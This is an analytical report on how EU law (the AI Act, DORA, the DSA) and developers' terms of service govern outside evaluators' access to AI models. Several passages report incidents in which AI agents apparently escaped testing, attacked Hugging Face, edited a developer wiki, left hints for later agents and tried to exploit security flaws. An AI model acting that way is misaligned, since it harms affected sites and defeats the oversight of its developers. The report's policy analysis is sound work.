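Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can decide how much of a model it needs to see, order the developer to open the model for testing, require the developer to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer for refusing. The Commission's AI Office, which carries out most of this work, gained these powers on 2 August 2026. Outsiders can ask the Office to use them but have no right of access of their own.

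### Four steps from a question to a fine

The powers cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 53 of the Act sets documentation and copyright duties for every developer that puts such a model on the EU market. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

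These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises developers to work out which timetable applies to each model.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, appears to have left the enforcement steps alone. The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* give the amended text and flag changes, and none of the four pages has a flag. The Omnibus mainly postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 and August 2028. The four steps are:

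| Step | When the Commission may take it | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | It wants the documents the Act requires, or needs other information to assess compliance. | Documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information it received is insufficient to assess compliance, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. | Access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code |
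| Measures (Article 93) | They are "necessary and appropriate". | Compliance with the Act, steps to reduce a risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | The developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules or failed to meet an earlier demand. | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission does not have to take every step in order, and can start with an evaluation if it suspects a systemic risk. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before any of the first three steps, but the Act does not require this.

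Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a recall, although a recall is far more drastic. A developer facing one would probably argue that the Commission had to evaluate the model first, because EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate.

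A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, far more than SB 53 allows for a single violation.

### Access as deep as an employee's

The Act mentions only interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify its state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. That could exceed what METR has at Anthropic, where its access excludes details of the models' architecture.

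The developer may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require it to turn off logging of the testers' activity, since the developer might otherwise work out from their queries what they were looking for. The Commission must specify the access it wants, and that access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. A developer could object, for example, to handing over model weights for a test that needs only queries.

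The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list it keeps, or from its scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the model's developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both have recent agreements with OpenAI. The Commission would not have to exclude them, but such agreements may make it harder to appoint the evaluators who know the most advanced models best.

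A developer can object in writing to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the regulation gives them no right to publish their findings. METR may see less at Anthropic than these experts could, but it can publish its conclusions.

The AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention inspections or interviews, so an investigation of the model itself depends more on what the developer hands over.

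### How a developer can defend itself

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A few of its outside lawyers and experts can normally see other parties' documents in full. The developer can argue that it was not negligent, or that the Commission missed the five-year time limit, which restarts whenever the Commission takes a step in the investigation, up to a total of about ten years. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

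All this could take years, so the regulation also allows interim measures. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

Under Article 93, the developer of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments to reduce that risk during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the case. Anthropic, for example, could not rewrite a binding commitment as it can its Responsible Scaling Policy. If it broke the commitment, the Commission could reopen the case.

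### Who can ask the Commission to act

The scientific panel of 60 independent experts has the most influence. Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can choose whether to act on an alert. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

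Companies that build AI systems on another developer's model have a right to complain that the developer has broken the Act. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to explain why they qualify and to provide enough detail for an assessment. Before dropping proceedings it opened because of such a complaint, the Commission must let the complainant give its views. Hugging Face could use this channel if it had built a system on one of OpenAI's models, but not merely because it was the victim of an attack.

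Ordinary users and campaign groups have a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which covers AI systems but not models. It expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A campaign group could therefore use it to complain that a chatbot manipulates its users, but not that the developer failed to test the underlying model for hacking ability. The group can still write to the Commission about the model, but it has no right to a decision.

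A whistleblower tool takes anonymous reports of violations from "eligible individuals professionally connected" to a developer, who might include embedded evaluators.

None of these routes gives an outsider access to a model. If a developer closed an evaluator's account on day 10 of 30, the evaluator could send its results to the AI Office and suggest an evaluation. Even if the Commission demanded access to the model, the evaluator could regain access only if the Commission appointed it as an expert.

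### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test those models, but its preamble allows either internal or independent external testing. Under the stricter General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety and security chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests.

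The chapter makes two exceptions to the external testing requirement. A developer can skip the test for a particular risk if the model is at least as safe in that respect as an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions. It can also skip the test if it began looking for qualified testers early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

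Signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access after release. However, each signatory chooses its own evaluators, and the Code gives no evaluator a right to be chosen.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act.

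Signing the Code is voluntary, and breaking it is not in itself an offence. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it meets its Article 55 duties, while a company that refuses to sign must show this another way. Under Article 89 the AI Office can monitor whether signatories follow the Code, and under Article 101 the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. By refusing to sign, Meta avoided the specific promise on external evaluators, but it must still test its models.

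The Commission may be reading that promise into the Act itself. In November its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters that the Act requires developers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The text of the Act gives a developer that has not signed the Code good grounds to dispute this.

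### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Until August the Commission depended on developers' consent, like the British and American institutes. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic came under pressure to provide Claude Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the powers applied, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". The Commission has not announced an evaluation of Mythos or any other model since then.

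The Commission has used its power to request information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 26 August 2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received requests. Some questions concerned copyright and training data. Others, for developers of the most advanced models, covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission asked what access developers gave external evaluators and how they followed up the evaluators' safety recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*. A developer that gives a misleading answer risks a fine, so evaluators may benefit from the Commission's questions.

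OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about that summer's break-ins before announcing them, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an OpenAI report on another incident. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had edited DseWiki, a German website for developers. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) describes how the agents stored results on the site, left hints for later agents and sometimes tried to exploit its security flaws.

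OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews). On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A duty to report incidents does little to uncover those the developer has not noticed.

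The Commission received OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to its requests on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced any measures or fines against either company.

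### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The main legal dispute is whether the Act applied to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts therefore doubt the Act covers the break-ins. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official answered that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

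On that view, the same careless test would be lawful if the agents happened to stay inside. The Commission could make a broader argument under Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But if the courts accepted that argument for models not yet on the market, the exemption would protect much less of the research at the largest developers.

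OpenAI could also object to the timing. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the power to fine began, so a fine for the attack itself might be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it fined OpenAI for failing to correct its risk assessment after 2 August, or for a misleading answer to a request.

The exemption also limits access before release, when an evaluation could prevent the most harm. A developer might refuse access to an unreleased model by arguing that the Act does not yet apply to it. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only for American organisations, so it could make a similar argument about that model.

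### Staff and political pressure

The unit enforcing these rules had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, published days before the powers began. Virkkunen gave a higher figure when Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity for the job. She said the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. She also cited support from the EU's cybersecurity agency.

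Forty specialists can read a developer's answers, but they would struggle to run deep evaluations of several companies' models at once. Independent experts could do some of that work, although the AI Office would still have to plan the tests and judge the results.

Political pressure may matter more than staff numbers. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could increase tensions with the United States. A recall would also hurt European businesses that rely on the model, which makes it hard for the Commission to threaten one convincingly.

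Asked what comes next, Virkkunen said that enforcement always begins with requests for information and that the Commission can also open investigations. She noted that several American states were already investigating, which makes it harder to portray the European inquiry as an attack on American companies. California filed its lawsuit about four months after the Hugging Face break-in. By early December, the Commission had also held its powers for about four months and was still assessing written answers.

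## Access rights of bank customers and platform researchers in European law

Unlike the AI Act, two other EU laws give some outsiders their own right of access. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to obtain audit rights from certain technology suppliers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles researchers to data from the largest online platforms and search engines, which have included ChatGPT since August 2026.

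### The audit clause in a bank's contract

DORA has applied since January 2025 and aims to keep financial firms running when their technology fails. Article 30 lists the terms that a firm's written contracts with technology suppliers must include. According to Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions*, the services covered include ongoing digital and data services. A language model that runs on the supplier's servers would normally qualify.

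The contract needs stronger terms if the service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. It must then give the firm, any third party the firm appoints and the firm's supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". According to the text on Cyberday, the supplier may not limit these rights through other contracts or its own policies. Inspectors may also copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations.

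DORA specifies what the audit clause must contain, but the firm has no audit right until the supplier signs the contract. After that, the supplier cannot remove the clause without the firm's agreement, though it can decline to renew the contract.

### A bank that buys a language model

Suppose a bank pays for a language model to screen payments for signs of money laundering. If the screening failed, the bank could break the law, so it would probably have to treat the screening as a critical function. The bank would not need the stronger terms for a model that only drafted its marketing emails.

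The bank could inspect the supplier's security controls, its records of failures, and the separation between the bank's data and other customers' data. It could also check when the supplier had changed the model and whether it had tested the new version first. The bank's right to examine the model's weights is less clear. The word "unrestricted" suggests that it could, but Article 30 grants access as part of monitoring the supplier's performance, so the bank would have to explain why that monitoring required the weights.

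Springlex's *Article 8 Contractual clauses*, from the detailed rules under DORA, allows a bank to use its own auditors, appoint a third party or, where appropriate, join other firms in a pooled audit, so several banks with the same supplier could send one team. The bank can accept certificates and the supplier's own audit reports in place of some inspections, but it may not rely on them alone over time and must keep its right to audit. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, for example in a shared data centre, the bank and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance.

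Under DORA, the bank must obtain these terms. A supplier that refuses to sign them does not break Article 30, but the bank must then find another supplier or keep the model out of critical functions. If the supplier signs and later shuts out the auditors, the bank can sue for breach of contract, end the contract or tell its supervisor. Ending the contract could be expensive if the bank has built its payment checks around the model.

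EU financial supervisors also directly oversee suppliers they consider critical to the whole sector. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, included Microsoft and the cloud businesses of Google and Amazon. Unlike banks, the supervisors can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months, if it refuses to provide information or admit inspectors.

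### What AI companies and cloud resellers offer

Microsoft, which sells access to language models through its Azure cloud, has standard terms for financial customers, which the resellers CDW and Bechtle have published. CDW's *Digital Operational Resilience Act (“DORA”) Variation* (2025) includes an amendment that gives customers and their auditors access to premises, systems, networks, staff, and the information and data "used for providing the outsourced function". Customers may check that Microsoft's services are secure, meet the agreed service levels, protect customers' data and comply with the contract. Bechtle's *Standard amendmends to the Microsoft Customer Agreement* lists the amendment among terms that customers can adopt without Microsoft's prior approval, so a small bank does not have to negotiate its own.

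The customer must give reasonable notice and agree a date with Microsoft. Microsoft oversees the audit but may not use scheduling to obstruct it. The customer pays $4,000 a day for each Microsoft employee who helps, plus travel. Ten days with five employees would cost $200,000 before travel, which gives banks one reason to pool their audits. When a financial supervisor carries out the audit, Microsoft bears its own costs. If Microsoft breaches the amendment, the customer may end the service without penalty, but CDW's terms do not release the customer from any minimum spending it has promised.

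The amendment covers only Microsoft's core online services. Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* has listed Azure AI among them, but another developer's model may come with a separate contract. Mistral AI, a French developer, has used terms that bind customers directly to Mistral even when they access its models through a cloud provider. A bank bound by such terms might be able to audit the data centre but might need another clause to audit the developer.

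Smaller AI companies have published DORA terms that avoid the stronger audit duty. CodeRabbit's *DORA Addendum* states that its code-review service does not directly support any critical or important function. DeepL's *DORA Addendum* assumes the same about its translation service, and Lovable's *DORA Addendum* (2025) contains the terms that Article 30 requires in every technology contract, even for non-critical functions. These clauses may well be accurate, but a bank that used such a service for a critical function would still need the full audit right. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral do not appear to have published DORA addenda, though they may have agreed terms privately with large banks.

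### CrowdTangle and the two routes to platform data

Researchers who study social media are not usually the platforms' customers, so they have no audit clause. For years many of them used CrowdTangle, Meta's free tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Researchers protested, but Meta could revoke their access, and no contract required it to keep the tool running. Meta offered academic and non-profit researchers a replacement, the Content Library, but most news organisations did not qualify for it.

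Article 40 of the DSA did not oblige Meta to keep CrowdTangle either, but it did require the company to give qualified researchers public data by some means. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as "very large". Researchers can use two routes:

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
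|---|---|---|
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who qualifies | Researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data. They may work for a non-profit or have no affiliation. | Researchers who meet the same conditions and belong to a research organisation |
| Purpose | To study systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to elections | To study such risks and the platform's measures against them |
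| Who decides | The platform | The digital services coordinator, a national regulator, in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| How the platform may object | It can reject an applicant who does not meet the conditions. | Within 15 days, it can ask the coordinator to change the request because it does not have the data, or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. |

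A platform that objects to a request for non-public data must propose another way to meet the researcher's needs, and the coordinator then decides. The coordinator also determines the technical, legal and organisational arrangements for access, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. For sensitive data, this could mean that researchers work in a secure environment instead of receiving a copy. The platform itself decides on applications for access to its public data, and this route led to the disputes with X.

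### Democracy Reporting International against X

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit, wanted to study posts on X before Germany's election in February 2025. It sued with the support of the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which brings test cases. The Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide access within 72 hours of the filing, Euronews (2025) reported. But in May the court lifted the order because DRI had waited too long to sue for the case to count as urgent, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. The court did accept that it could hear such a case even though X's European company is in Ireland, as GFF's *Strengthening Research Access to Platform Data Across the EU* (2025) explains.

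DRI moved faster before Hungary's election of 12 April 2026. It applied to X for data on 5 November 2025, X refused on 12 December, and DRI went to court five days later. A different judge ruled that German courts had no jurisdiction. DRI appealed, and on 17 February the Berlin Court of Appeal (2026) ordered X to provide public data through an online interface, without quotas, until the end of June. The order covered live and historical data and specified items including the text of posts, likes and replies, and public details about users.

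The judge held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce in court themselves. X had argued that only individuals could be researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims. The judge answered that the DSA also covers civil society organisations, and that political aims do not stop them from doing research. DRI could sue in Berlin because X's refusal would cause harm where DRI planned to do its work.

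Where researchers sue affects whether they can afford to. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, point out that most of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, where litigation is expensive and losing can be ruinous. The three work for DRI and GFF, so they are describing their own victory, but they acknowledge that other German courts are free to disagree with the ruling. It was also interim, and X could still demand a full trial.

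Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026) reported that the order took effect immediately. DRI had also asked the court to threaten X with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but the judge refused because German procedure does not allow such threats in advance when a court orders an act that only the defendant can perform. If X disobeyed, DRI would have to return to court to ask for a penalty, which German law caps at €25,000 each time. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, writing on 6 March, did not say whether X had granted access.

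### The Commission's fine and X's appeal

The Commission can enforce Article 40 for all researchers at once. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, the first fine under the DSA. Two concerned X's paid "blue checkmark" and its advertising archive (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The third, X's treatment of researchers, accounted for €40 million of the fine.

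*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the Commission's findings. During the first five months of the duty to give researchers access, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. X mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. It rejected researchers for being outside the EU, although Article 40(12) does not require them to be in it. Anyone could buy equivalent access for $5,000 a month, which makes it hard to argue that the data was too sensitive for researchers.

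In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to fix researchers' access to its data. X promised faster screening and free access, and agreed to stop using its terms to forbid eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public data automatically) (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit of them. The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, note that X had changed auditors after an earlier DSA audit criticised it.

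X, its owner Elon Musk and xAI Holdings filed appeals against the fine with the EU's General Court on 16 February, the day before the Berlin ruling, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. Samuel (2026) warns in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* that a successful appeal could change what all platforms owe researchers. A coalition of researchers has asked the court for permission to take part.

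Researchers can win access and still receive incomplete data. Bekavac and Palmieri tested the tools that Meta and TikTok provide under Article 40(12). They ran dummy accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded everything the apps delivered, and then requested the same posts through the tools. Meta's tool left out 49% of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. TikTok's tool supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to users. The missing fields included moderation labels and signs that a platform had made a post less visible, which researchers would need to study the platform's own conduct.

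The DSA does not define "publicly accessible" data, and Meta has changed its definition three times since it launched its tool. A platform can therefore reduce what researchers receive without closing any accounts. A court or the Commission could overrule the platform's definition, but researchers would first have to discover what was missing.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* describes it as the first AI chatbot to receive the designation. The extra duties apply from January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

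Researchers will then be able to use both routes in Article 40, but the route for publicly accessible data may offer them little. Anyone can read millions of posts on X, while most ChatGPT conversations are private and each answer depends on the question. Researchers could argue that answers available to any user are publicly accessible, so OpenAI must let them submit many questions automatically. No court appears to have decided this.

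The route for non-public data looks more promising. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect researchers to study how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, and whether OpenAI's measures against systemic risks work. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, already has vetted access to Google data and is using it to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Requests about ChatGPT will go to the Irish coordinator, and OpenAI can object if a request threatens its security or trade secrets.

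It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messaging. They argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission agrees, researchers could ask for data about harm to users' mental health in ordinary conversations. Otherwise, they may have to limit their requests to data about search.

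Even on the broader reading, Article 40 covers risks from a service that people in the EU already use, so it would not help an evaluator who wanted to test an unreleased model for hacking ability.

### How far these rights could extend to AI models

A bank's audit right can give outsiders access to a developer's offices and systems, but it exists to protect the bank. A bank could, in principle, appoint METR to audit the model that screens its payments. METR could check whether the service was secure and reliable, but it would struggle to justify testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under terms like Microsoft's, METR would also have to keep the information it received confidential.

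DORA's method of regulating customers would be easier to copy than its subject matter. A developer can easily refuse one customer's request for an audit, but it has more to lose if the law forbids a whole industry to buy without one. For example, legislators could allow hospitals and government departments to use a model for critical work only if its developer accepted independent safety audits. However, this would give outsiders no leverage over models that developers use only internally, which have no customers.

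The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to platform data without requiring them to buy anything, and Democracy Reporting International (DRI) enforced that right two months after going to court. That is quick for a lawsuit but too slow for an evaluator who is promised thirty days of access and loses it on day 10. A judge might also be less willing to help the evaluator. The Berlin judge granted DRI an interim order partly because the data was already public, so the order would do X little harm if it later proved wrong. A later judgment could not undo the damage if a developer were ordered to give access to its model's weights and they leaked.

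The procedure for non-public platform data would suit AI models better, because a regulator can weigh the security risk and set the conditions of access. The rule that a platform must propose an alternative when it objects to a request would also be useful, since a developer could offer tests on its own computers instead of releasing its weights. But a right to data alone would not be enough, because model evaluators have to run the model, while platform researchers mostly analyse records of past activity.

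Evaluators would also need a way to check that they had received the right model. Bekavac and Palmieri could detect missing posts because they had recorded what ordinary users saw. If a model has been released, evaluators can similarly compare the answers they get with those the public gets, but an unreleased model has no public version to compare against.

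## Terms of service and independent testing by researchers

A researcher with no contract and no statutory right can still test a released model by opening a customer account. Independent testers have found many flaws this way, including safeguards that fail in less common languages. But the developer's terms of service often forbid the tests that matter most for safety. Some developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test in good faith, but that promise does not necessarily stop the developer from closing a tester's account.

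### What users agree to

American consumers use ChatGPT under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Claude under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Anthropic forbids automated access to its consumer products, so a researcher who wants to run thousands of prompts needs an API, an interface through which software can query the model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern that access. The main clauses are:

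| | OpenAI, consumers | Anthropic, consumers | Anthropic, API customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the terms | 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm the user. Others apply once posted. | At Anthropic's discretion. Continued use counts as agreement. | 30 days after posting or notice, and not retroactively. Changes made in response to new law apply at once. |
| Suspension | If OpenAI determines that the user broke the rules, the law requires it, or the use could cause harm | Without notice, if Anthropic believes the user broke the rules or the law requires it | If Anthropic reasonably believes the customer broke the rules or the service is at risk, among other grounds |
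| Ending the service | Advance notice, and a refund of unused prepayments | At any time without notice. Anthropic may end a subscription for any reason. | 30 days' notice if Anthropic has no particular reason |
| Disputes | Private arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days. Small claims can go to court. | Courts in San Francisco | Private arbitration, though either side may ask a court for an order |
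| Most a user can recover | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is higher | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is higher | 12 months' fees, with an exception for some intellectual-property claims |

Users can enforce the notice periods and refunds, but almost everything else depends on the developer's judgement. Suppose an evaluator is testing Claude through an ordinary API account. If Anthropic decided on day 10 to end the contract without a reason, it would have to leave the contract in force until day 40. But if it reasonably believed that the evaluator had broken its usage policy, it could suspend the account at once and owe nothing for the lost time.

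None of these terms guarantees that a particular model will remain available. OpenAI promises notice before it discontinues its "Services", but it defines these as products such as ChatGPT, so the promise may not cover the retirement of one model within ChatGPT. Researchers therefore have little assurance that they can repeat an experiment on the same model.

Developers' terms of service broadly limit testing. OpenAI forbids users to bypass its "protective measures or safety mitigations". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) without prior authorisation. Google's general terms of May 2024 also forbid jailbreaking and adversarial prompts, except in Google's own testing programmes. Google promises reasonable notice of material changes to these terms, except for new services and in urgent situations, and requires disputes to be heard in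 courts in Santa Clara County, California.

The dispute clauses also favour the developers. OpenAI may go straight to court to stop misuse of its services, but a user who wants a closed account restored must normally go to an arbitrator. Anthropic's American consumers agree not to oppose a court order against them if they break its usage rules, and to pay its legal fees arising from an alleged breach. California courts can refuse to enforce unfairly one-sided terms, but a researcher would have to risk a lawsuit to find out whether a court would enforce these.

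### When American courts reject a change

A company cannot always change a contract by posting new terms online. Talk America took over Joe Douglas's long-distance telephone contract and put new terms on its website, including extra charges, compulsory arbitration and a ban on class actions. Douglas kept using the service for four years and said nobody had told him about the change. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a federal appeals court held that customers have no duty to keep checking a website for new terms, and that nobody can agree to an offer without knowing about it.

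Under that ruling, Anthropic could not treat continued use alone as acceptance of a change if the user had never received notice of it. Notice by email or inside the product would greatly strengthen its position. OpenAI's promise of 30 days' notice largely avoids the problem for changes that harm users, but not for those it considers too minor to announce.

In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), customers sued the video-rental company for sharing their rental choices on Facebook, and Blockbuster tried to send the case to arbitration. Blockbuster's terms let it change any of them at any time, with immediate effect. A federal court in Texas held that the arbitration clause was illusory because Blockbuster could have rewritten it even for disputes that had already arisen.

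Anthropic's API terms avoid this problem by ruling out retroactive changes. OpenAI's arbitration clause covers claims that arose before the terms existed, but users can reject an update to the clause within 30 days and keep the version they last accepted. OpenAI's choice of California law would also help it. *Harris* applied Texas law, while California courts have sometimes upheld a company's one-sided power to change a contract by requiring the company to use it in good faith.

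These cases protect users from new obligations but do not guarantee them continued service. Douglas could avoid arbitration, but the ruling did not require Talk America to keep him as a customer on the old terms. Likewise, a researcher who successfully challenges a new ban on publishing test results could publish the results she already has but still lose her account afterward.

### Stronger rules for European consumers

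The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 protects consumers from standard terms that, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance against them. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a business change a contract without a valid reason stated in it, or end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice unless it has serious grounds. However, the annex allows changes to open-ended contracts if the consumer gets reasonable notice and may end the contract.

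An unfair term does not bind the consumer, though the rest of the contract normally still applies. Consumer organisations can challenge such terms in court, so no individual user has to pay for the case.

Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive of 2019 covers changes to the product itself. It applies to services supplied over a period of time, including some that consumers receive in exchange for personal data. Apart from updates needed to keep the service as promised, a supplier may change it only if the contract gives a valid reason, the change costs the consumer nothing extra, and the supplier explains it clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the supplier must also give advance notice, and the consumer has 30 days to end the contract free of charge.

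Suppose a developer replaces the model in a paid subscription with one that is noticeably worse at coding. A French subscriber could cancel and recover the unused part of the fee, but could not make the developer bring back the old model. Subscribers lose their Article 19 right to cancel if the developer offers to let them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still works as promised.

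Both developers promise European consumers more than American ones. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* require the company to act "reasonably and objectively" when it decides that a user's conduct justifies a suspension. Users can sue in their local courts, and changes to the terms are not retroactive. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) generally give users 30 days' notice of important changes. Subscribers who bought through Anthropic's website can cancel for a partial refund if they reject a change.

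A professional tester, such as an employee of an evaluator, probably cannot use these protections, because both directives define a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or profession. Anthropic's European consumer terms have a similar limit. OpenAI applies California law to commercial and business use and requires those disputes to be resolved in San Francisco. A student testing a chatbot out of curiosity may still qualify as a consumer.

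### A researcher tests a chatbot without permission

Suppose a researcher suspects that a popular chatbot will explain how to make a toxin if someone asks in Zulu. To test this, she opens an account and sends several hundred prompts without first asking the developer for permission.

The most likely consequence is an account ban. The developer's monitoring software can detect repeated questions about toxins but can't reliably determine the reason for them. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to limit or close an account if it suspects a policy violation. A banned researcher also loses access for any other work she does through the account, and she can appeal only to the company. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws.

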